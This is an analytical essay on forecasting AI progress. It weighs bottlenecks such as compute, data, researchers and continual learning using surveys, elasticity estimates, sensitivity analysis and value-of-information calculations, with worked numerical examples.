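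| Time horizon required | Doublings | Months, if the pace stays the same | Months, if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| Ten years of work | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Any length at all | No limit | No limit | 45 |

If AI's time horizon doubles at a steady pace, someone who thinks a superhuman coder needs a ten-year horizon should expect it to arrive two and a half years later than someone who thinks a one-month horizon is enough. If each doubling is faster than the last, the difference is only nine months, and AI would reach a time horizon of any length by the end of 2028. How much weight the required horizon deserves therefore depends on whether the doublings accelerate.

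Lifland had already revised the gaps model in May 2025 after earlier feedback, which moved its median from 2028 to 2030. titotal thought this dealt with some of the objections but not most. The forecasters replied that even a flawed model is worth publishing if it is the least bad one available, because it shows where their dates come from and gives critics something definite to correct. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This objection is reasonable if there are good grounds to expect the trend to change, but the forecast then has to rest on those grounds rather than on a graph of past progress.

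In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model that forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did. This was mainly because AI speeds up research less along the way in the new model. The new model still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes.

In *Q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), the weights instead reflect how much each forecaster trusts three methods of estimating when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, and the model combines the methods. One new method uses uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. The forecast now depends less on a complete list of gaps, but readers also learn less about which missing skill matters most.

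By the update's estimate, AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate slowdowns, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a substantial probability.

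### When to add delays and when to take the longest

Delays add up when one piece of work can't start until another has finished. If a new data centre takes four years to build and researchers then need three years of experiments in it, the wait is seven years. If they can run the experiments elsewhere during construction, the wait is four years. Most large projects include some work that must be done in sequence and some that can be done in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that the world could train engineers and build power plants while building chip factories, but that the factories need tools made with other specialised tools.

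In the office-work forecast, there was a 20% chance of a five-year wait for power, a 30% chance of a one-year wait for data and a 50% chance of an eighteen-month wait for continual learning. If the waits come one after another, the expected delay is 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.75 = 2.05 years. If they run side by side and are independent, only the longest counts. The calculation is then

- power is short: 0.2 × 5 years = 1.0 year
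- power is fine, but continual learning is missing: 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.5 years = 0.6 years
- only data is short: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 year = 0.12 years

for a total of 1.72 years. The two totals are fairly close because usually no more than one of the waits happens. The weights change more, as shown by how much time the forecaster would save by removing each bottleneck.

| Bottleneck removed | Time saved if the waits are in sequence | Time saved if they run side by side |
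|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.0 year | 0.82 years |
| Data | 0.3 years | 0.12 years |
| Continual learning | 0.75 years | 0.48 years |

Data loses more than half of its weight, because solving a data shortage achieves nothing while the developers are still waiting for something else.

Taking the longest of the average delays underestimates the wait when several uncertain pieces of work run in parallel. Suppose there are two, and each is independently equally likely to take one year or three. Each takes two years on average, but there is a 75% chance that at least one will take three, so the average wait for both is 2.5 years. With five such pieces, it is more than 2.9 years. A long list of parallel bottlenecks therefore justifies a later date, even when none of them looks worse than the rest.

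The order of the work also affects the probabilities. Suppose three steps must be done one after another, and each independently has an even chance of taking two years or six. Any one of them would certainly finish within twelve years if it started today, so a forecaster who multiplied their separate probabilities would get 100%. But the whole sequence finishes within twelve years only if at most one step is slow, and the chance of that is 50%. The product is too high because it gives every step the full twelve years.

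## What do surveys and data say about how much each input matters?

Most of the probabilities and delays in the previous section were the forecasters' own judgments. Evidence for such numbers can come from interviews, surveys, AI companies' spending and a few small experiments. These sources differ on which input matters most, partly because they address different questions.

### Counting mentions in interviews

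Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven interviews raised compute as a constraint and five raised data, but that doesn't mean compute matters about twice as much.

The number of researchers who mentioned an input doesn't measure how much it matters, because the counts combine opposite opinions. Some of the researchers who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

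The totals also depend on how the interviewer sorts the answers. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Field and colleagues discuss this separately from compute and data, but it would come first if it were on the same list. Compute also came up separately in ten transcripts as a reason companies might keep their best models to themselves, since serving customers uses chips that their own researchers need.

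Different participants would probably have produced different totals. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, ten of them through recommendations and professional contacts. One researcher did the interviews and developed the categories alone. The study is useful for finding candidate bottlenecks and the arguments for them, which is closer to its purpose.

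### Imagining the past decade with less

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked machine learning researchers to estimate how much less AI would have progressed if one input had been scarcer over the past decade. The survey had 738 responses, but each question went to only some respondents.

| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Its cost fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
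| Training data | Half the effort went into datasets | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much money | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as much research effort | 25% |

These answers are much closer to weights than a count of mentions is, because they estimate how much the outcome changes when an input changes. But they add up to 220%, so they can't be shares of progress. The total can exceed 100% because the inputs overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and hardware, and because when two inputs are both necessary, cutting either one can cause a large loss.

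The imagined changes also differ in size. By the end of the period, hardware would cost four times as much as it really did, not twice as much. If respondents treated this as two halvings with the same proportional effect, each halving would reduce progress by about 37%, since two such reductions leave about 40% of it (0.63 × 0.63). Hardware would then rank below data and algorithms and only just above funding. But hardware would have been about twice as expensive on average over the whole period, so the original ranking may be fair if respondents had that average in mind.

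*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the question in a larger survey in October 2023. It received 2,778 responses in all, again with different questions for different people. Respondents still thought hardware had the largest effect, but algorithms fell from joint second to joint last, with researcher effort. The new survey recruited from five conferences and a journal instead of two conferences, which might explain some of the change. Grace and colleagues also received suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, and think some people may have misunderstood the question. They conclude that the fairly even spread of answers counts against the idea that cheap computing was the dominant cause of progress.

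Researchers who know the field well can still be poor at forecasting it. Respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. About three years after the survey, in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. Answers also depended on how the questions were worded. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years when asked for dates, but within 34 years when asked for probabilities.

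*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an older survey, had a similar problem with compute. In it, 51.2% of participants expected unlimited computing resources to at least double the rate of progress. Their combined forecast also gave a more than 75% chance that a compute trend described in 2018 would continue for ten years. On that trend, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Growth has since slowed to roughly fourfold a year.

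### Talent or compute?

Researchers gave almost the opposite answer when asked about their own projects. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, conducted for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
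|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if their budget doubled | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

The two surveys measure different kinds of scarcity. AI Impacts asked what would happen if the whole field had half as many equally good researchers, and some of the lost work might have duplicated what others were doing. Gelles and colleagues asked how important "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" were to a single project. Every project needs some skill, so nearly everyone will call it important, even if one more expert would add little. The question about a doubled budget is a better guide to weights because it shows what people would buy next, and talent still ranks first by a wide margin.

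That margin may not apply to a forecast about the most advanced models. Two-thirds of respondents worked in academia, while a few companies train the largest models. CSET reports that researchers who used more compute worried more about running short of it and more often made it their top spending priority. A forecaster whose target depends on those companies should therefore give compute more weight than the averages suggest. However, 43% of respondents had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

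The respondents also expected the weights to change. While 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the past decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so in the next. For better algorithms, the share was 31% for the past decade and 53% for the next. The 2022 and 2023 surveys are now mainly historical evidence, since researchers answered them before AI agents could do much of the coding in a research project.

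### Giving better judges more weight

A Delphi study tries to get more out of experts than a single questionnaire can by having them answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own, often over several rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used this technique, but its experts ranked questions and methods for forecasters to work on, not the inputs to AI. Their priorities included checking past forecasts and evaluating measures of AI performance. The study therefore provides no weights for bottlenecks, although a new panel could use the same procedure to produce them.

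A Delphi panel normally gives its members equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that tests experts first. Each expert estimates quantities that the analyst already knows or will soon learn, giving a low, a middle and a high figure for each. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The experts who do best on this test get the most weight on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

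Suppose two experts each give a low, middle and high figure for ten test questions. The true answer falls within Ada's low-to-high range nine times, split almost evenly around her middle figures, and above it once. It falls below Ben's range three times and above it three times. Cooke's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Ada scores 0.68 and Ben 0.002, so Ben would get almost no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving very wide ones.

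There is reasonable evidence that performance weighting works. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines accuracy with narrow ranges. Equal weights did better on accuracy alone but gave much wider ranges.

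Cooke's method is harder to apply to AI because the test questions need to resemble the real ones. An expert could be very good at estimating chip deliveries or the size of next year's training runs but have no special insight into when someone will solve continual learning. The method also weights experts rather than bottlenecks, so the panel would still have to estimate a probability or a delay for each bottleneck.

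### What companies' spending suggests

AI companies' spending gives some evidence of how much each input matters. If markets are competitive, an input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula for combining inputs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that leading AI companies spend 59–75% of their research money on compute and the rest on researchers. At their central figure of 67%, 1% more compute would raise research effort by about 0.67%, and 1% more researchers would raise it by about 0.33%.

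This weight measures the gain from relaxing a bottleneck, and it puts compute well ahead of people, unlike the CSET survey. But it applies only to small changes. To predict what would happen if AI supplied a thousand times as much research labour, a forecaster also needs to know how well labour can replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu try to measure how well compute and staff substitute for each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the study whose two models produced opposite results. They use 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. They check how the ratio of compute to staff changed as staff became more expensive relative to compute. If companies responded by using far more compute per person, the two are probably good substitutes.

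The same records can support both answers. In a hypothetical lab, compute for training and research grows a thousandfold over several years while staff grows fourfold, and an hour of a researcher's time becomes ten times as expensive relative to a unit of compute. Compute per researcher has therefore risen 250-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices. This implies an elasticity of substitution of log 250 ÷ log 10, or about 2.4, which makes compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

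Now suppose that research depends on experiments almost as large as the latest model. Each experiment needs a thousand times as much compute as before, so the laboratory can run no more of them than it used to. Relative to an hour of a researcher's time, an experiment has become a hundred times as expensive (1,000 ÷ 10). The laboratory kept paying for experiments because researchers couldn't do without them, so experiments per researcher have fallen only fourfold. The elasticity is therefore log 4 ÷ log 100, or 0.3.

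The actual estimates are further apart. The table also shows the estimates Whitfill and Wu get when they change the data or how they calculate compute prices.

| Data | Elasticity if research needs compute of any kind | Elasticity if it needs near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
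| All 27, with different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, though −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They describe the results of all these checks as similar. But 0.89 is below 1, and in their view compute can hold back an intelligence explosion when the elasticity is below 1 and probably can't when it is above.

In practice, how far the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1. Suppose compute stays fixed, starts with half the weight, and AI supplies unlimited research labour. Research effort could then rise by at most 8% with an elasticity of 0.1, 2-fold with 0.5, and about 325-fold with 0.89, a ceiling too high to matter for most forecasts.

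The least reliable figure in the data is the amount of compute that companies use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of the compute for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Ostrovsky's figures for OpenAI suggest a much smaller share for final training runs. Part of the gap may come from how each source classifies unreleased models.

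The elasticity also affects estimates of whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement. Ho and Whitfill define the return to research as 1 if doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, and 2 if it quadruples it. A return above 1 allows AI to keep speeding up its own improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. But these assume that extra AI researchers increase the whole research effort in proportion. With an elasticity of 1 and two-thirds of the weight on compute, the estimates fall by two-thirds, to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would gradually slow unless compute grew too.

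Both sets of estimates leave out ideas that companies take from outside. For example, Ho and Whitfill point to language models that use a technique inspired by work on computer vision. If outside research grew more slowly than the companies' own, the true returns would be higher than the estimates based on company records.

### If compute grows more slowly

Another way to weight compute is by how much delay a shortage would cause. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate this delay for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. A compute slowdown therefore delays progress in two ways, by slowing both the growth of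 training runs and the improvement of algorithms.

If time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, the model simplifies to

growth in time horizon = c × growth in compute,

where Whitfill and colleagues estimate c from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years at that rate. If compute grew half as fast, it would take 8.6 years.

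Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projection that its spending will grow more slowly after about 2028. Under that projection, AI systems that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown.

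They test part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test. This supports the link between training compute and ability but does not test the assumption that research labour never limits algorithms. That assumption rules out an intelligence explosion from better software alone. Someone who thinks AI researchers can make up for missing compute should expect a shorter delay.

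Other evidence suggests that compute and algorithms are hard to separate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers of the largest models have gained far more from new algorithms than developers of small ones. If most improvements only help at large scale, a limit on compute also slows algorithmic progress. A forecaster who treats the two as independent would then give compute too little weight.

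Recent progress has been faster than the model's starting trend. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. For the formula to hold with the same value of c, OpenAI's compute for research and training would have to be growing almost twice as fast as it did before 2025. If it isn't, something else is contributing, such as better training methods or AI's own help with research. METR's tasks have also changed, so the two rates may not be fully comparable.

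### Feedback from automated research

If AI's help with research is part of the explanation, its strength should affect the weight of every other input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong that help would have to be for progress to speed up without more compute or human researchers. It measures AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For progress to speed up, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers puts the actual gain at around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. AI's help therefore isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although there is evidence that it is getting stronger.

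*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

This can be consistent with the finding that compute and researchers could be poor substitutes, because Whitfill and Wu study the short run, with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues add a second source of feedback, in which a richer economy pays for more research. Research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Compute might hold back an explosion for the first year and matter much less by the fifth, so its weight depends on the date in the forecast. The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, including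 the speed of automation, which is one of the things a forecaster would most like to know.

Several of these studies share authors, so a forecaster shouldn't treat each one as independent evidence for or against compute. Parker Whitfill is an author of the time-horizon forecast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and both estimates based on company records. Basil Halperin and colleagues contributed to more than one of the growth models.

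### Experiments on the compute question

Past spending can't show what a company would have discovered with a different budget, so Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing their results. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests either surveying research managers or varying labour and compute at random, possibly with AI agents in place of people.

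Agents make such an experiment much cheaper. Suppose one group has the usual number of agents and amount of compute, and a second has ten times as many agents but the same compute. If the inputs start with equal weights, the second group's research effort should be about 1.8 times as high with an elasticity of 0.5, and 4.3 times as high with an elasticity of 2. A third group, with ten times as much of both, would help test whether agents duplicate one another's work. If its output rises only fivefold, they probably do, and the experimenter can allow for this when estimating the elasticity.

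Some tools for studying how much each input matters already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an AI agent spends a fixed budget on generating data, training models and evaluating them. Researchers can change the budget while keeping everything else the same.

The first results are small and mixed. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips, with three attempts at each. An AI reviewer's average score for the papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that poor experimental design limited the agent, not a lack of compute. That conclusion is reasonable for this agent and these projects, but a better agent might benefit from the faster chips. The study also found that AI reviewers rate such papers more generously than people do, which makes the score a weak measure of research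 progress.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) finds that, across 312 runs, those that used a larger share of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 when the agent and model were held fixed. Among runs that used more than three-quarters of the budget, the correlation was only 0.12 and may have been zero. However, the agents chose how much to use, so the link may exist because agents continue when their search is going well, rather than because more compute raises scores. Assigning budgets at random would separate the two explanations.

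None of this tests whether discoveries from small experiments still work in the largest models, the main point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. If the discoveries do still work, researchers can replace one huge experiment with many small ones. Finding out requires a training run at the largest scale, which very few organisations can afford. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still leaves the effect of compute bottlenecks to future research.

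AI companies could improve the estimates just by publishing more about their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to report how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Even a yearly figure for spending on experiments would let Whitfill and Wu replace the assumption that research always uses a third as much compute as training.

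## Which bottlenecks change the forecast most?

Once every bottleneck has a number, a forecaster can use sensitivity analysis to find out which numbers the forecast depends on. This involves changing the assumptions and measuring how far the forecast moves. The simplest version changes one assumption at a time, so it misses the ways bottlenecks affect one another.

### One change at a time

The invented forecast about office work gave 80% to power, 70% to data and 50% to a method for continual learning, for an overall chance of 28%. The forecaster can make each of the three certain in turn and leave the other two alone:

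- power: 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, a gain of 7 percentage points
- data: 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 40%, a gain of 12 points
- continual learning: 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 56%, a gain of 28 points

Continual learning ranks first here, although data ranked first when the question was how to spend a fixed budget. This calculation ignores cost and assumes each problem is completely solved.

The three gains add up to 47 points, but making it certain that all three bottlenecks are solved would add 72. The other 25 points come from interactions between the bottlenecks. For example, making power certain adds 7 points today, but it would add 14 if continual learning were already solved, raising the forecast from 56% to 70%.

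The method can fail completely when the scarcest input sets the limit. If a laboratory has enough power for five units of work and enough chips for five, adding only power or only chips doesn't increase its output. Changing one input at a time therefore gives both a weight of zero, although together they are the whole constraint.

### Sharing out the uncertainty

Variance-based sensitivity analysis lets all the inputs vary together. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the method works out how much of the outcome's variance comes from each input. If Y is the outcome and Xᵢ is one input, the first-order index is

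Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

An input's first-order sensitivity index is the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that input's true value and nothing else. To calculate it, the forecaster fixes the input at one value and averages the outcome over all the other inputs, repeats this for the input's other values, and divides the variance of those averages by the outcome's total variance.

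The total-effect index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

An input's total-effect index is the share of the forecast's variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of every other input. It includes the input's interactions with the others.

In the office-work forecast, Y is 1 if the milestone happens and 0 if it doesn't. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of Y is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.202. Power has an 80% chance of being in place. The milestone's chance is 35% if power is in place and zero if it isn't, so the variance of the milestone's chance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.35², or about 0.020. That is about 10% of the variance of Y.

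Power makes a difference only if data and continual learning are both in place, which has a 35% chance. In that case, power contributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Power's total effect is therefore 0.35 × 0.16 = 0.056, or 28% of the total variance.

| Bottleneck | Gain if made certain | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 7 points | 10% | 28% |
| Data | 12 points | 17% | 42% |
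| Continual learning | 28 points | 39% | 69% |

The first-order indices add up to 65%, and interactions account for the other 35%. The total effects add up to 139% because each interaction counts once for every input involved. To simplify a model, a forecaster can safely drop an input with a total effect near zero, but a low first-order index alone isn't enough reason to drop one.

These shares measure uncertainty about what will happen, which remains even if the forecaster is sure of the probabilities. They differ from the 4%, 11% and 85% in the first table of weights, which measured how much the 28% might change if the forecaster reconsidered each probability. Both calculations assume that the inputs are independent.

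### What matters in models of AI progress

Researchers have done less of this work on real AI forecasts than the forecasts' influence might suggest. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modeled "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. Davidson moved each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one, held the rest fixed, and ranked the seven that mattered most.

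| Rank | Input | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | Compute needed to train AGI with the methods of 2020 |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | How many times more compute AGI needs than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | How much effort is lost when more researchers work at once |
| 4 | Returns to software research | How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research |
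| 5 | Ease of automating AI research | How much easier it is to automate than other work |
| 6 | Unautomated tasks | How far they hold back research |
| 7 | Thinking time | How far running an AI for longer can replace a bigger training run |

In the model, scarce compute for experiments can also hold back software, but this bottleneck isn't among the seven. Whitfill and Wu's later estimates of how easily researchers can replace compute ranged from about zero to 2.6. If Davidson had tested a range that wide, the bottleneck might have ranked higher, since testing too narrow a range can make an input look unimportant.

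Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls the ranking a "superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. One problem is that the top two inputs can't vary independently. If AGI needs only a thousand times more compute than today's largest run, the gap between today's AI and AGI can't be a millionfold. Davidson therefore also ran 10,000 simulations that varied all the inputs together, with correlations, and discarded the impossible combinations. Discarding those combinations alone cut the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

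The simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive work. Lowering the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000 brought that date forward to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

A bottleneck can push two forecasts in opposite directions. For a given AGI training requirement, a larger gap between it and the requirement for AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner. The less capable AI arrives earlier, attracts investment and helps with research. A forecaster who says only that the gap is "important" leaves out whether it delays AGI or brings it closer.

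*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also uses the gap. It assumes that once automation gets going, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates an equal share of the remaining work. That share is a quarter if the gap is 10,000-fold and an eighth if it is 100-million-fold. The unautomated tasks then hold back the economy more when other tasks can't easily replace them or when workers are slow to move into them. By default, the model lets workers move instantly, which weakens bottlenecks. But *GATE* reports that the speed at which workers move typically has only a modest effect on growth, so it deserves less weight than its role in the theory suggests.

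Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a simpler model from 2023, gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The model estimates the compute needed for an AI to write scientific text that a human judge can't easily distinguish from an expert's. Epoch AI published a range for each input but did not rank the inputs by importance. Judging from the formula, much of the uncertainty comes from how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect statistical judge to tell the AI's writing from the expert's. Epoch AI's estimate of this multiple, informed by a staff poll, had a middle range of about 10 to 290.

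The model converts that 30-fold range to compute using a scaling law, which relates a language model's errors to its size and training data. Under this law, cutting the avoidable error tenfold takes about three million times as much compute, so the judge's range grows to nearly four billion-fold before later adjustments narrow it. The published range for the yearly rate of algorithmic progress compounds to only about 5,000-fold over seven years. A good experiment with human judges would therefore have helped this forecast more than better data on algorithms.

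The dates from these older models are now mainly of historical interest. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. Updating his takeoff model to match moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson had deliberately assumed slow algorithmic progress, with a doubling every two and a half years, and warned that a faster rate could bring AGI forward by two to five years.

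### Putting one forecaster's numbers into another's model

When two forecasters disagree, swapping their inputs can show where the disagreement lies. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model based on "biological anchors", such as the computing done by a human brain. It estimates how much compute transformative AI would need and when a developer could afford it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters predicted several of the same inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports what happened when the institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model.

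| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

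With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that enough compute would be available by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to around 2090. Spending growth made the biggest difference, followed by the price of compute. Spending that doubles every 2.5 years grows about a thousandfold over 25 years, compared with eightfold if it doubles every 8.4 years. The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, but not enough to offset this.

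Some of the disagreement came from the tournament's questions. They covered the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. They also covered algorithmic progress only in image recognition, where Cotra expected it to be faster than in AI generally.

The swap also shows that these five inputs explain only part of the disagreement. Cotra's inputs give a 78% chance that the compute will be available by 2100, and the superforecasters' inputs give 60%. But when the institute asked the superforecasters directly about its measure of transformative AI, economic growth of more than 15% a year by 2100, they gave it only a 3% chance. The inputs therefore account for 18 of the 75 points between Cotra's model and the superforecasters' own view. Much of the rest probably comes from doubts about the model, or about its estimate of how much compute is needed, which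 the tournament didn't cover. The two forecasts also measure different things, since the model's is about being able to afford the compute and the superforecasters' is about economic growth.

Both sets of inputs are now out of date. Hadshar found that both forecasts of compute per dollar were already wrong by 2023, as was the superforecasters' figure for the largest training run. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2026 that a leading run costs $500 million, which is 14 times the superforecasters' figure for 2024 and half of Cotra's for 2025. They also estimated that algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year, so the compute needed halves every five to twelve months, faster than either side expected. The 20% and 46% are no longer useful as forecasts, but the swap correctly showed that spending was something to watch.

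### Which question to answer next

A forecaster with limited time also has to decide what to investigate. The value of information measures how much answering a question is expected to change the forecast. Even if one answer would change the forecast dramatically, the question may have little value if that answer is very unlikely.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, express this as the percentage of the uncertainty that an answer would remove. One way to calculate it for a yes-or-no event with probability p uses entropy:

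H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures uncertainty, from 0 for a certainty to 1 for a coin toss. The 28% office-work forecast has an entropy of 0.855. Learning whether power will be in place has an 80% chance of raising the forecast to 35% (entropy 0.934) and a 20% chance of lowering it to zero (entropy 0). The expected entropy is therefore 0.747, so learning the answer would remove 13% of the uncertainty on average. Learning the answer for data would remove 21%, and for continual learning 42%.

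Forecasters can't know in advance whether a method for continual learning will exist in 2030, so they have to rely on early signs. In the first section's example, a laboratory demonstrates a model that keeps its new skills for months, which would raise the forecast to about 45%. Two years without such a result would lower it to about 17%. These figures are consistent with today's forecast of 28% only if the demonstration has a 40% chance of happening. Waiting to see whether it happens would remove only about 8% of the uncertainty, less than a definite answer about power would. The most important bottleneck is therefore not always the best one to investigate.

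*Conditional Trees* applies this idea to the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their forecast, and then to give a forecast conditional on each event. A team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Although these forecasts concern risk rather than progress, the same procedure would work for bottlenecks.

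Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose 13 of the questions for a longer survey. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these, and 11 experts answered a few each. The table gives the questions with the highest average scores, including one that the researchers added later for the superforecasters.

| Group | Top question for 2030 | Top question for 2050–2070 |
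|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Do AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money? (3.6%) | Does AI kill over a million people without an effective response? (6.3%) |
| Experts | The same question (1.3%) | Is there still no AGI that shows good signs of being safe? (14.7%) |

The question closest to an AI bottleneck was whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030. It ranked second among the superforecasters' questions for 2030, with 1.7%.

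On average, the 2030 questions from the interviews were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This is good evidence that the interviews help, but the ranking of the questions is much less reliable. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between question scores within either group's 2030 list or the superforecasters' later list. One question they picked at random from the bottom half of the first round ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

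A single person also produced most of the superforecasters' top score for 2030. This person gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life, but would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. Half of their probability of extinction therefore came from cases where it did. Their answers gave the question a score of 25%, while the other seven scores averaged about 0.5%.

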